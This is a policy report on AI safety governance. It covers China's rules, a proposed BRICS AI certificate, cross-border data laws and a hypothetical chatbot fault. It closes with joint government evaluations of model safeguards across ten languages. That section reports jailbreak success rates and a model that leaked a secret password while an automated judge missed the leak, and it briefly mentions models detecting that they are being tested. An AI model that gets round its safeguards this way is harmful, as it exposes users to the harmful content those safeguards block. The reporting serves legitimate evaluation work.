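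Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, does cover loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons. 崔 and colleagues classify it as a policy rather than a law, and it carries no penalties.

Some Chinese organisations run such tests anyway. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of Chinese and foreign models that covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", but it could not rule out that most had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about red lines offers little reassurance about current ones. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments that include testing models for dangerous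 behaviour. Neither the evaluations nor the commitments determine whether a service gets a filing number.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced a plan to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The plan is not a law, and its effect on extreme risks will depend on whether the new standards include tests that a model can fail.

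### Why a separate regime?

The Interim Measures are officially meant to protect national security, the public interest and people's rights while helping the industry grow, and they give development and security equal weight. The 2025 standard adds that generative AI has created many new risks and urgently needs a safety baseline.

Consistency is another argument for a separate Chinese test. An earlier draft of the standard prohibited largely the same content as China's general rules for online content, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. If Beijing accepted a foreign certificate in place of its own test, a chatbot could publish things that a Chinese website may not. A government that wants to keep those rules therefore needs its own political test. But the argument doesn't explain why China would also need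 its own tests for privacy or age discrimination, except where language and local law make a difference.

Critics abroad doubt that safety is the main aim. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the draft *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* with a comment that the draft mainly targets content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Zou, in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, more mildly describes the Interim Measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. The question counts partly support both views. Questions about core values make up more than a third of the required minimum, but questions about discrimination make up a slightly larger share.

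CSET also worries that the regime may be too weak. In its introduction to the final standard, it welcomes the added detail on personal data and copyright, but doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The penalties in Shanghai and the inspections in Jiangsu don't resolve this doubt, because they dealt with services that had skipped the filing. It is much harder to check whether a company that filed actually cleaned its training data or retested its model after the last update.

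## Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa and the proposed BRICS certificate

BRICS has no AI certificate because its members haven't agreed on a test, on laboratories to run it or on accepting each other's results. They would also struggle to enforce such an agreement. The EU can pass a law that binds all its members, but BRICS has no founding treaty, regulator or court, and it acts only when every member agrees.

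The idea of a certificate comes mainly from a Russian-Indian project intended to award a "BRICS seal of approval". BRICS leaders' declarations are much vaguer.

### What the leaders have agreed

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued their first separate statement on AI, the *BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its guidelines cover civilian AI, and countries can apply them through their own laws or international frameworks. The leaders want the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, and they call for independent audits to guard against biased systems. They don't name an auditor, and the statement contains nothing about certificates, mutual recognition or incident reports.

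The leaders also write that countries must avoid fragmented and duplicated governance "at all costs", but they support every country's right to set its own rules, which is hard to combine with the first aim. To reconcile these aims, they propose "interoperable standards", which would let different national rules work together. For example, two countries could accept the same report on how many emergencies a triage chatbot catches and each apply its own pass mark, without either having to change its law.

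Another passage warns against using standards to keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. A BRICS certificate could itself have this effect. If the only approved laboratories were in Moscow and Delhi, a start-up in Addis Ababa would have to pay for testing abroad.

In December 2025 Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister who represents Moscow in BRICS negotiations, said it was too early to speak of a unified AI framework. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, he described the talks as an effort to align national positions and principles, and said no common rules had taken shape. Sanctions have cut Russian technology companies off from many Western customers, so Moscow has more reason than most members to want a BRICS certificate. Ryabkov's caution is therefore fairly good evidence that none was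 close.

Little changed in 2026. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May and committed their countries to implementing the Rio statement, according to NDTV. But Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* reports that they disagreed about the Middle East and produced no joint declaration, so India, as host, issued a document instead.

The leaders did better in September, when they adopted the New Delhi Declaration by consensus. Xinhua's Chinese summary places the passage on AI under economic growth. The leaders call AI a huge opportunity, especially for the Global South, and praise the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Elsewhere they welcome cooperation between their national standards bodies. The summary mentions no AI certificate, test centre or agreement to accept each other's approvals. It may leave things out, but it covers undersea cables and a forum for small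 businesses, so it would probably have mentioned a joint AI certificate, which would have been bigger news than either.

In *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, recommends that members draw up "BRICS Guidelines for AI Security Assessment and Certification". A specialist in BRICS cooperation would hardly have recommended this in May 2026 if the guidelines already existed.

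### The Russian-Indian project

Sber, Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers, describes the project in *Standardisation of AI solutions*. Russia and India signed a memorandum of cooperation on 30 September 2023, which Sber compares to a "visa-free" regime for high-tech products. Experts from both countries are now writing joint white papers on how to evaluate AI. They want matching standards, so that a company from one country can enter the other's market without a second licence.

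The pilots cover healthcare and agriculture, where Sber sees large markets and serious consequences from errors. The next step is a network of accredited test centres in both countries, which would check products against collections of medical scans, satellite images and similar data. A product whose performance is "at least equal to that of a human" would receive the BRICS seal. Russia and India hope to then promote their methods worldwide as an alternative to Western standards.

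Sber's account is inconsistent about how far the project has progressed. Sber first says that the two countries have launched a unified evaluation system, but later places the test centres in the "next stage" and describes the pilot as a sandbox where the partners are still adjusting their methods. The second description is more specific and probably closer to the truth. If so, the project so far consists of a memorandum, some joint drafting and a plan.

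Sber is also far from neutral. It belongs to TC 164, the Russian standards committee that leads the work, and it uses the same article to advertise its Indian branch to companies that want to trade with Russia. Neither the Rio statement nor Xinhua's summary of the New Delhi Declaration mentions the project. Sber names the Chamber for Indo Russo Technology Collaboration as the Indian partner. Such a chamber can bring companies together and help write standards, but it can't license medical software. For a Russian diagnostic tool to reach Indian hospitals without a second licence, India's medical device regulator has to accept the Russian tests, and Sber does not report that the regulator has agreed to do so.

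Sber has a reasonable argument for separate standards. It thinks international standards mostly carry over Western rules, which may not suit developing economies. Local tests can also catch faults that foreign ones miss. However, TC 164 also mirrors the international subcommittee on AI standards and adapts its work for Russia, and India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Much of a Russian-Indian standard would therefore probably look familiar to a European auditor, even though its promoters present it as an alternative to the West.

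### As good as a doctor?

Anyone can understand the comparison with a human, and it measures what a product does, which a certificate for a company's management process does not. It also gives testers a target number, while the EU's AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But a system can be as accurate as a doctor and still be much more dangerous.

Suppose a test centre uses 1,000 chest scans, of which 50 show cancer:

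| | Cancers found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 healthy people | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 45 | 95 | 90% |
| AI system | 30 | 40 | 94% |
| Program that calls everyone healthy | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The AI system is more accurate than the doctor but misses 20 cancers where the doctor misses five. The useless program is more accurate than both. Sber does not say which measure the test centres would use. The centres could avoid this problem by requiring the system to match the doctor on sensitivity and specificity separately, as is common in medical research.

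Averages can also hide poor results for some groups of patients. Suppose 900 of the scans come from modern city hospitals and 100 from rural clinics with old machines, and the doctor is right 90% of the time in both. A system that is right on about 93% of the city scans and 70% of the rural ones scores 90.7% overall and passes. Patients in the rural clinics would then get a certified product that is wrong three times as often as the doctor. This is a serious risk for a seal meant to work in both Russia and India, because the mix of scans in the library would partly determine which systems pass.

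A further problem appears only when many clinics use the same product, so a test that compares one system with one doctor can't show it. If two doctors each miss 5% of strokes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same stroke about once in 400 cases. Real doctors find many of the same cases difficult, so they miss the same stroke more often than that. But a patient who takes the same scan to two clinics with the same AI system may get the same wrong answer twice, so the second opinion adds almost nothing.

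It also matters which doctor the system is compared with. A system that equals a tired general practitioner may be far worse than a specialist. But a system slightly worse than a radiologist could save many lives in a district that has no radiologist, and the rule would deny it a seal. It would be fairer to compare the system with the care patients would otherwise get, but that care varies from place to place, so a single BRICS-wide pass mark would be too lenient for some hospitals and too strict for others.

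Our triage chatbot would be harder still to test this way. A library of scans has fixed questions and known answers, but a frightened patient may leave out the most important symptom, which a good nurse would ask about. Testers would need to run whole conversations in each language and check whether patients follow the advice. Privacy, security and the effects of later updates need separate tests, because a doctor's score is not a useful benchmark for them.

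For some risks, matching human ability is the reason to worry, as when an AI model can help design a pathogen as well as an expert biologist can. Comparison with humans is therefore a much better criterion for narrow products than for the general-purpose models on which many products now run.

### National rules

A common certificate would have to fit into national law, and the members regulate AI very differently. *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence* (Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov, 2026) compares the five countries that made up BRICS before its recent enlargement. It describes strict, content-focused regulation in China and experimental sandboxes in Russia. India prefers light rules that encourage innovation, Brazil tries to balance innovation with rights, and South Africa is building its framework gradually.

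Outside China, most of the instruments written specifically for AI do not bind companies in general:

| Country | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Experimental legal regimes, 2020 | Law, for approved trials |
| Russia | National AI strategy to 2030, 2019 | Policy, approved by presidential decree |
| Russia | AI ethics code, 2021 | Voluntary scheme |
| India | Labelling rules for AI-generated content, 2026 | Law, for online platforms |
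| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Guideline |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024 |
| Brazil | AI plan for 2024–2028 | Investment plan |
| South Africa | National AI Policy Framework, 2024 | Policy framework |
| South Africa | National AI policy, 2026 | Draft policy |

Russia's 2020 sandbox law lets companies try out new technology under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules. Since 2024, companies that test AI this way have had to insure against the harm it might cause, and a commission investigates any harm that occurs. These requirements bring the sandbox closer to a safety regime, but they apply only to companies that take part in a trial.

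India's November 2025 guidelines advise relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and propose a national database of AI incidents. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, also recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for secure AI. Many countries negotiated the declaration, so it isn't a statement of Indian policy, but it is consistent with India's domestic approach.

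Brazil's bill would go furthest. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and sets duties for others, including a duty to report serious incidents. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on it a year after the Senate passed it. If the bill becomes law in that form, a Brazilian regulator will probably find European evidence more useful than a Russian-Indian seal, because it will cover more of what Brazilian law requires.

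South Africa's 2024 framework and 2026 draft are earlier steps towards rules and contain nothing an inspector could enforce. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang et al., 2026) lists both in its survey of members' national AI strategies.

In all four countries, our Canadian company would mainly have to deal with medical device rules and data protection law. A BRICS certificate would save the company time only if the device regulators accepted it in place of some of their own checks.

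### Shared principles instead of one rulebook

Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov argue that BRICS is aiming for an "overlapping consensus", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, so they do not see these differences as a failure. In their version, countries agree on general principles because each can interpret them to suit its own interests. China and Brazil can both sign up to "safe" AI, although China includes political content in its tests and Brazil's bill is about people's rights.

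The case for this approach is mostly practical. Eleven countries with very different political systems are unlikely to agree on one rulebook, and waiting for one could delay useful cooperation for years. Loose principles also let smaller groups go ahead. Russia and China set up a working group on AI in September 2025 and, according to the three authors, want to make their standards compatible without merging them and to create joint sandboxes for cross-border AI. Early cooperation has centred on medical AI and other less politically contentious fields. The Russian-Indian project fits the same pattern.

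The paper's statistical evidence is weaker than its argument. It reports a clear shift towards sovereignty in technology, based on counts of the words "sovereignty", "inclusiveness" and "fairness" in the BRICS summit declarations from 2020 to 2025. But mentions of sovereignty in passages on technology rose only from zero to two, and one of the two concerned satellites. Fairness appeared once in such passages in 2025, down from twice the year before. The Rio statement is much better evidence, because it devotes a whole part to digital sovereignty.

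An overlapping consensus also works less well for certificates than for declarations. A declaration can leave "safe" undefined, but members can't set a pass mark for laboratories to apply without finding out whether they mean the same thing by it. China could hardly accept a certificate that skipped its tests for political content, and a Brazilian government that cares about free expression would have good reason to refuse one that included them. The members could leave out political content and certify only, say, how accurately a system reads medical scans, which would be modest but probably useful.

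Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov recommend a faster procedure for BRICS members to recognise each other's certificates and a digital platform for aligning standards. They admit that a gap remains between what BRICS declares and the mechanisms it has, and list unequal levels of technology, competition between national AI industries and conflicting rules among the causes.

BRICS members mean different things by "digital sovereignty", the principle that is supposed to unite them. In Jiang's account, Russia wants its own chips, models and algorithms. India stresses having enough computing power of its own, but buys Nvidia chips for its national platform and works with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia put more weight on citizens' rights to know about algorithms and to hold someone responsible for them, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates link sovereignty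 to computing centres run on green energy. A certificate that rewarded products free of American technology would suit Russia, but many Indian start-ups would not meet its standard.

Members also have disputes unrelated to AI. Before they could adopt the New Delhi Declaration, negotiators had to deal with differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over the conflict in the Middle East, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). Consensus gives every member a veto, so a dispute like this could hold up a certificate that all eleven governments would otherwise accept. The declaration also commits members to respecting the "diversity of national systems", according to the English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), and any government can quote that phrase to justify keeping its own test.

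There is still a decent case for trying. Jiang and colleagues argue that rich countries have led the writing of AI rules and that BRICS members risk having to follow them. They work at a Chinese university and want BRICS to have more influence, but many smaller countries share the complaint. Ethiopia can't easily build laboratories for every kind of AI product, so it could benefit from shared test centres with expertise in its languages and crops, provided it has some say over how they work. If Russia and India write the tests without the other members, Ethiopia will still be following foreign rules.

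### South Africa's proposal

At the New Delhi summit, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa made a different proposal, calling on BRICS to set up an international mechanism for the "independent scientific evaluation of AI", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). It would come with principles for human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that get stronger as AI becomes more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI. Whitehead (2026), in *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*, reports that Ramaphosa cited Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic.

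The proposal seems better suited to BRICS than a certificate is. Evaluators can publish what a model can do and how it fails without deciding whether anyone may sell it, so members would not have to agree on a pass mark first. China and Brazil could each judge the results by their own concerns. The link between capability and safeguards also covers dangers that the comparison with a doctor leaves out, such as help with biological weapons.

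Ramaphosa's outline leaves the hardest questions open, including how evaluators would get access to the models. Many of the most capable ones belong to American companies that have no duty to cooperate with BRICS. Unless those companies chose to help, evaluators could test their models only as ordinary customers do. Chinese models that anyone can download would be easier to study in depth, and could look worse simply because evaluators had examined them more closely. The mechanism would also need money and staff that no single member controls. Otherwise, few people outside the group would trust its verdict on a model from Moscow or Beijing.

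Mandatory incident reporting needs national laws, because BRICS can't fine a company that doesn't report an incident. South Africa could start by adding this requirement to its own rules. Other members could then copy or improve those rules, including the definition of a "serious incident".

Xinhua's summary of the New Delhi Declaration does not mention the proposal. Diplomats usually settle most of a declaration before the leaders speak, so the omission is weak evidence of what the other governments think. China takes over the BRICS presidency in 2027 and will have a lot of influence over whether the proposal returns to the agenda. Chinese companies make most of the group's leading models, so they would face many of the evaluations.

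## Data laws and the movement of test data and logs

The kind of evaluators Ramaphosa has in mind would need evidence from several countries, as would anyone investigating an accident with an AI product. Four kinds of law can stop that evidence from crossing a border. Personal data law protects the people the data describe, state secrets law protects what a government has classified, and trade secrets law protects a company's confidential know-how. Export control keeps sensitive technology from foreigners a government doesn't trust with it.

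| Evidence | What it is for | Law most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Repeating a test | Usually none, but state secrets law if they draw on classified knowledge of weapons |
| Model outputs | Seeing what went wrong | Personal data law, if an answer repeats a user's details |
| User logs | Reconstructing an accident | Personal data law |
| Training-data records | Finding the cause | Trade secrets law, and personal data law if they describe real people |
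| Model weights | Running or examining the model independently | Trade secrets law and export control |

Trade secrets law lets a company decide whether to disclose its own information, so an American laboratory can usually show its training records to an Indian regulator if it wants to. The other laws can prevent disclosure even when the holder of the records is willing.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Most evaluators don't need the weights, because they can send questions to the model over the internet.

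### The European Union

The EU doesn't generally require personal data to stay in Europe, but its privacy law, the GDPR, requires that they remain protected when they leave. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, describes the required protection as substantially the same as in the EU, with extra safeguards for health data under Article 9. The European Commission can recognise that a whole country's law protects data well enough. It did this for Canadian businesses in 2001, and the EU and Brazil recognised each other's laws on 27 January 2026, according to Gen Temizer's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026). Hospitals sending data to China, India or Russia need another legal ground, most often a contract with approved privacy clauses. Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR.

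Article 48 of the GDPR also makes foreign authorities' orders for personal data enforceable only under an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance (quoted in the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR*, 2025). Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* explains that a foreign request is not in itself a reason to hand data over, though other legal grounds may exist. A hospital would need one legal basis for disclosing the data and another for sending them abroad. Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR* notes that the guidelines cover requests to organisations in Europe, not exchanges between authorities.

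Article 78 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers company secrets. One paragraph preserves officials' ability to share warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. The drafters probably had EU member states in mind, but the paragraph does not rule out a warning to the Indian government. The next paragraph lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

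Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish between publishing a secret and showing it in confidence to a regulator. The distinction is sound, because competitors can copy what a company publishes but not what a regulator keeps confidential. The provision on confidentiality arrangements partly makes this distinction, but only for countries that have signed such an arrangement.

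### China

China's rules on transferring data abroad depend on what the data contain and how many people they describe. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) exempt data from activities such as trade and academic cooperation if they include no personal information and no "important data" (Article 3). Important data are those that could harm national security or the public interest if they leaked. Companies need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them to or have publicly designated the data as important.

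Health records are sensitive personal information, for which the conditions are much stricter:

| Sensitive records sent abroad since 1 January | What the sender needs |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 people | A standard contract with the recipient, or certification of its data protection |
| 10,000 people or more | A government security assessment |
| Any number, if the sender runs critical infrastructure | A government security assessment |

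The text puts exactly 10,000 in both of the first two groups. The general exemption for small transfers excludes sensitive information, so even one patient's record needs a contract or certification. A separate exemption covers emergencies in which sending the data is "really necessary" to protect someone's life or health. It would fit a hospital asking a foreign developer for urgent help with a patient better than it would fit a six-month inquiry.

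The rules can be stricter when foreign authorities request data. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law and Article 41 of its Personal Information Protection Law forbid organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a foreign medical regulator counts as a law enforcement body, so a cautious hospital would ask first. State secrets law could also cover the CAC's unpublished test results, because it has protected the "work secrets" of government bodies since 2024.

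### India

India's new rules on cross-border data transfers do not take effect until May 2027, 18 months after the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published them in the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). Dhumal complains in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet* that lawyers already treat the rules as binding, and adds that the government has not published a list of restricted countries. Sector-specific rules, such as the central bank's requirement to keep payment data in India, already apply.

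Dhumal calls India's new system more permissive than the GDPR because companies may send data to any country that India has not restricted. This is true for ordinary business, but Rule 15 lets the government set conditions for making personal data available to a foreign state, its agencies or anyone under its control. A foreign safety regulator is such an agency, so India could set stricter conditions for sending data to an accident investigator than to an advertising company.

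Under Rule 13(4), India's localisation rule, the government may specify personal data that certain large data holders must keep in the country, along with "traffic data" about how that data moves. An investigator might need the traffic data to work out which version of a model answered a patient.

Other Indian rules only ensure that records exist. From May 2027, companies will have to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, then erase them unless another law requires longer retention. CERT-In (2022), the government's computer emergency team, already requires companies to keep 180 days of system logs in India. However, according to Mondaq's *New Cyber Security Directions Issued by CERT-In*, the team's published answers to questions allow storage abroad if companies can produce the logs within a reasonable time. But CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security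 Directions of 28.04.2022* states that it is not a legal document, so a company that relies on it takes some risk.

### Russia

Russia has the strictest localisation rule of the four. Since July 2025, Article 18(5) of its personal data law, Law 152-FZ, has banned the use of foreign databases to record or store Russian citizens' data when collecting it, with a few exceptions such as journalism. B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025) notes that it is now unclear whether a company may keep a second copy abroad. This is probably still allowed, because the law retains a procedure for sending data abroad, and in August 2026 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, described that procedure as unchanged, according to Lidings' *Roskomnadzor "Open Day" on Personal Data* (2026).

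Under Article 12, the sender must notify Roskomnadzor before transferring data. It can then send the data immediately to countries that Roskomnadzor considers "adequate", but must wait ten working days before sending it elsewhere, unless someone's life or health depends on the transfer. Countries that had joined a Council of Europe privacy convention used to count as adequate automatically. Kurbanov and Mikheeva (2026), in *Cross-border transfer of personal data in Russia*, explain that a law of July 2026 ended this. They expect no immediate change, since the convention's members are still on Roskomnadzor's list of adequate countries. Soloviova (2026), in *The Criteria For "Adequate" Protection of Personal Data in Foreign Countries*, expects Roskomnadzor to review all 89 countries on the list.

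Roskomnadzor can also ban a transfer, for example to protect Russia's defence or economic interests. The sender must then make sure the foreign recipient destroys any data it has already received, so an investigator abroad could lose the evidence partway through an inquiry.

The most restrictive provision covers anonymised data. According to the text of Law 152-FZ published by ConsultantPlus, a Russian legal database, Article 13.1 lets a ministry collect these data, including health data, from companies and public bodies and combine them in a state system. Users can analyse the data only inside that system, and they cannot give even the results to foreigners unless a treaty, a federal law or a presidential decision allows it. If the Russian-Indian test centres used scans from this system, an Indian company might not be allowed to see its own product's score.

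### The fault in Lyon

The hospital in Lyon has found that our Canadian company's triage chatbot told six women who were having heart attacks to stay at home. The same chatbot is on the market in India, and the country's medical device regulator wants to know whether to suspend it.

| Evidence | How it can reach Delhi |
|---|---|
| Model version, dates and a description of the fault | As it is |
| Conversations with invented patients, and the chatbot's replies | As they are |
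| Number of emergencies tested and missed | As it is, if the groups are large enough |
| The six women's conversations | After anonymisation |
| Their blood tests and heart traces | As a short anonymised summary |
| The company's technical file | From the company, or from an EU authority under a confidentiality arrangement |
| Full patient files with names | Not at all, in practice |
| The American laboratory's weights | Not at all, unless the laboratory agrees and export law allows it |

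Test conversations with invented patients are the most useful evidence for the regulator in Delhi, and the easiest to send because they contain no real patient's words. Suppose the doctors in Lyon write 200 conversations with invented women who are having heart attacks, and the chatbot tells 31 of them to stay at home. The regulator in Delhi can translate the same conversations into Hindi, run them the same afternoon and suspend the chatbot if it fails in Hindi too.

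Anonymising the real conversations takes more work than deleting names. Neighbours could easily recognise a 41-year-old violinist who collapsed at a rehearsal on 14 July, so the hospital would have to remove her job, the date and the rehearsal. But if she said the pain began while she was playing, and the chatbot attributed it to a strained shoulder, her playing may explain the mistake. The hospital would need to replace it with another activity that strains the shoulder, then check that the chatbot still gives the same bad advice.

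The company in Canada needs the originals, and the law makes this transfer easier. The EU recognises Canadian law, so the hospital needs no special contract to send them. The company may already have the logs, in which case the hospital only has to tell it when the six conversations took place. But the company can't simply forward the logs to Delhi, because it offers its service to people in France and so the GDPR binds it directly.

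If the hospital were in Chengdu, it would need a contract or certification to send six real conversations abroad, or an emergency that justified sending them without either. In Moscow, it would have to notify Roskomnadzor first and might have to wait before sending them. In India, it would face few obstacles from the new data law before May 2027. The hospital could normally send the invented conversations abroad from any of the four places.

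### Testing without moving the data

Evaluators can often avoid the problem by running the test where the data are stored. A team in Lyon could run Delhi's test on French records and send back only the results. However, if the chatbot's servers are in the United States, every French record the team enters leaves Europe. To prevent that, the company would have to run the model on a European server, which needs the American laboratory's consent. Delhi would also have to trust a team it can't supervise. Under Article 4 of China's rules, a Chinese laboratory can receive foreign patients' data, process them and send them back without a contract or assessment, as long as it adds no personal or important data from China.

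Sharing only scores is simpler, but an overall score can hide a fault that affects one group of patients, as with the chest scans from rural clinics. The hospital could publish a score for each group, but scores for small groups can reveal information about individuals. If it reports six misses among 12 women with heart attacks on Monday and seven among 13 on Tuesday, anyone who knows which woman arrived in between learns that she had a heart attack and that the chatbot missed it. Regulators can hide small numbers or add a little random error, but both make the results less informative for the rarest patients.

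Synthetic cases, such as the 200 invented conversations, avoid most privacy problems because they don't describe real people. They work well once doctors know what fault to look for, but finding an unknown fault is harder. If a fault appears in one in every 200 conversations, testers need about 600 realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the fault appears only when patients describe their pain in a way that no invented patient does, testers won't find it even with a million invented conversations. Some teams use AI to generate cases from real records, but the AI may copy parts of them, so someone has to check for copies.

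Secure computing could protect both the laboratory's weights and the hospital's records. In a "trusted execution environment", a chip keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The laboratory and the hospital would each send in encrypted data, and only an agreed report would come out. The protection depends on the chip's design, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips. A government that distrusts American technology may not accept an American chipmaker's guarantee. Encrypted patient records can still count as personal data, so encryption doesn't settle the legal question. The report can also leak details if nobody limits what it contains. Other methods compute on data without ever decrypting them, but they are too slow to be practical for testing a large chatbot.

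### Does localisation block safety cooperation?

Data laws mostly don't block the sharing needed for warnings and repeat tests. Methods, invented test cases, overall scores and incident summaries seldom contain anything that these laws protect, so a government usually can't cite its privacy law as a reason for refusing to share a test method. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* reports that China's internet regulator has confirmed that general data can flow freely if it contains no personal or important data.

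Russia's state datasets are an exception because Russian law can prevent the score, as well as the data, from being shared. Tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons may be another. The questions themselves can be dangerous, and a government may classify both the questions and the answers.

The claim is much stronger for investigations into causes. Delhi can use invented conversations to confirm that the chatbot is dangerous, but it may need real logs to learn whether the cause is a model update, the medical database or a rare turn of phrase. Even then, the obstacle is often something other than localisation. The EU has no general requirement to keep personal data within its borders, but its ordinary privacy rules keep the six women's files from Delhi, and would still do so if every localisation law were repealed.

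If a foreign company deletes its logs or refuses to cooperate, a local regulator with access to a copy kept in the country can still find out what happened. A ban on sending copies abroad doesn't help investigators in this way, although it may protect patients from a foreign government that wants their records for other reasons. BRICS leaders want developing countries to have better access to data, but only within the laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security, so their statement leaves each government to decide how much to release.

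Caution may keep more evidence from being shared than the law does. Because a European hospital risks a heavy fine under the GDPR for sharing too much and no penalty under data law for sharing too little, its lawyers have good reason to hold back even the invented conversations until someone has reviewed them. Regulators could fix much of this at little expense by publishing a list of what a hospital can send abroad without asking.

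## Shared evaluations between governments

Some governments already test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the BRICS countries, which include China, India, Brazil and Russia, is a member.

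The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in late 2025. It publishes methods and test reports but does not issue certificates. Its joint tests are good evidence that local testers find faults that an English-language test misses, but those testers all worked within a common test design.

### The Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software to mark the answers.

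Evaluators should first decide what they want to learn and check that the test measures it. They should then look for the prompts and settings that get the model's best performance, because a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak. The guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for this tuning and reporting results only on the rest. Evaluators should also run each question several times, compare a sample of the automated scores with human judgements, keep full logs and report any sign that the model detected it was being tested.

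These practices would make a French result easier to compare with a Korean one. But the guide sets no pass marks and doesn't cover how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model helps people do harm. Two governments could follow it fully, get the same score and still disagree about whether to allow the product. Mutual recognition agreements would determine whether either must accept the other's result.

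### Ten languages

In February 2025 the Network tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes started with 699 prompts and produced more than 6,000 new translations in nine languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The original prompts consisted of 251 "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

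Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People fluent in the language then judged the answers, and their verdict counted if it differed from the third model's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report doesn't identify which model was which. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. On these tests, only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Safeguards for intellectual property were the strongest in most languages.

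| Language | Software and people disagreed | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | In Japan's own tests, jailbreaks of one model worked 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some answers slipped into English and invented facts |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some answers gave a warning, then part of the harmful instructions |
| Farsi | 8.9% | On 21 prompts, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not |
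| French | 8.3% | Acceptability was within about one point of English on average |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, and 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | One model answered half the prompts entirely in English |
| Malay | 5% or less | Some answers drifted into a similar language |
| English | 5% or less | Privacy safeguards were weaker than in other languages |

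The software was usually too lenient. Japan's team checked 400 answers from each of two models on crime, privacy and intellectual property. Human reviewers found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable, and the software caught only 52 of those. In a French test, the evaluators told a model to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that the password was not "Delta012", and the software marked the secret as kept.

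The results come from a single run in each language, although repeated trials in English and Japanese gave similar results. Most languages had few human judges, who could see the software's verdict, which may have influenced them. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The gaps between languages are more useful, because they show what an evaluator can miss by testing only in English.

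### AI agents

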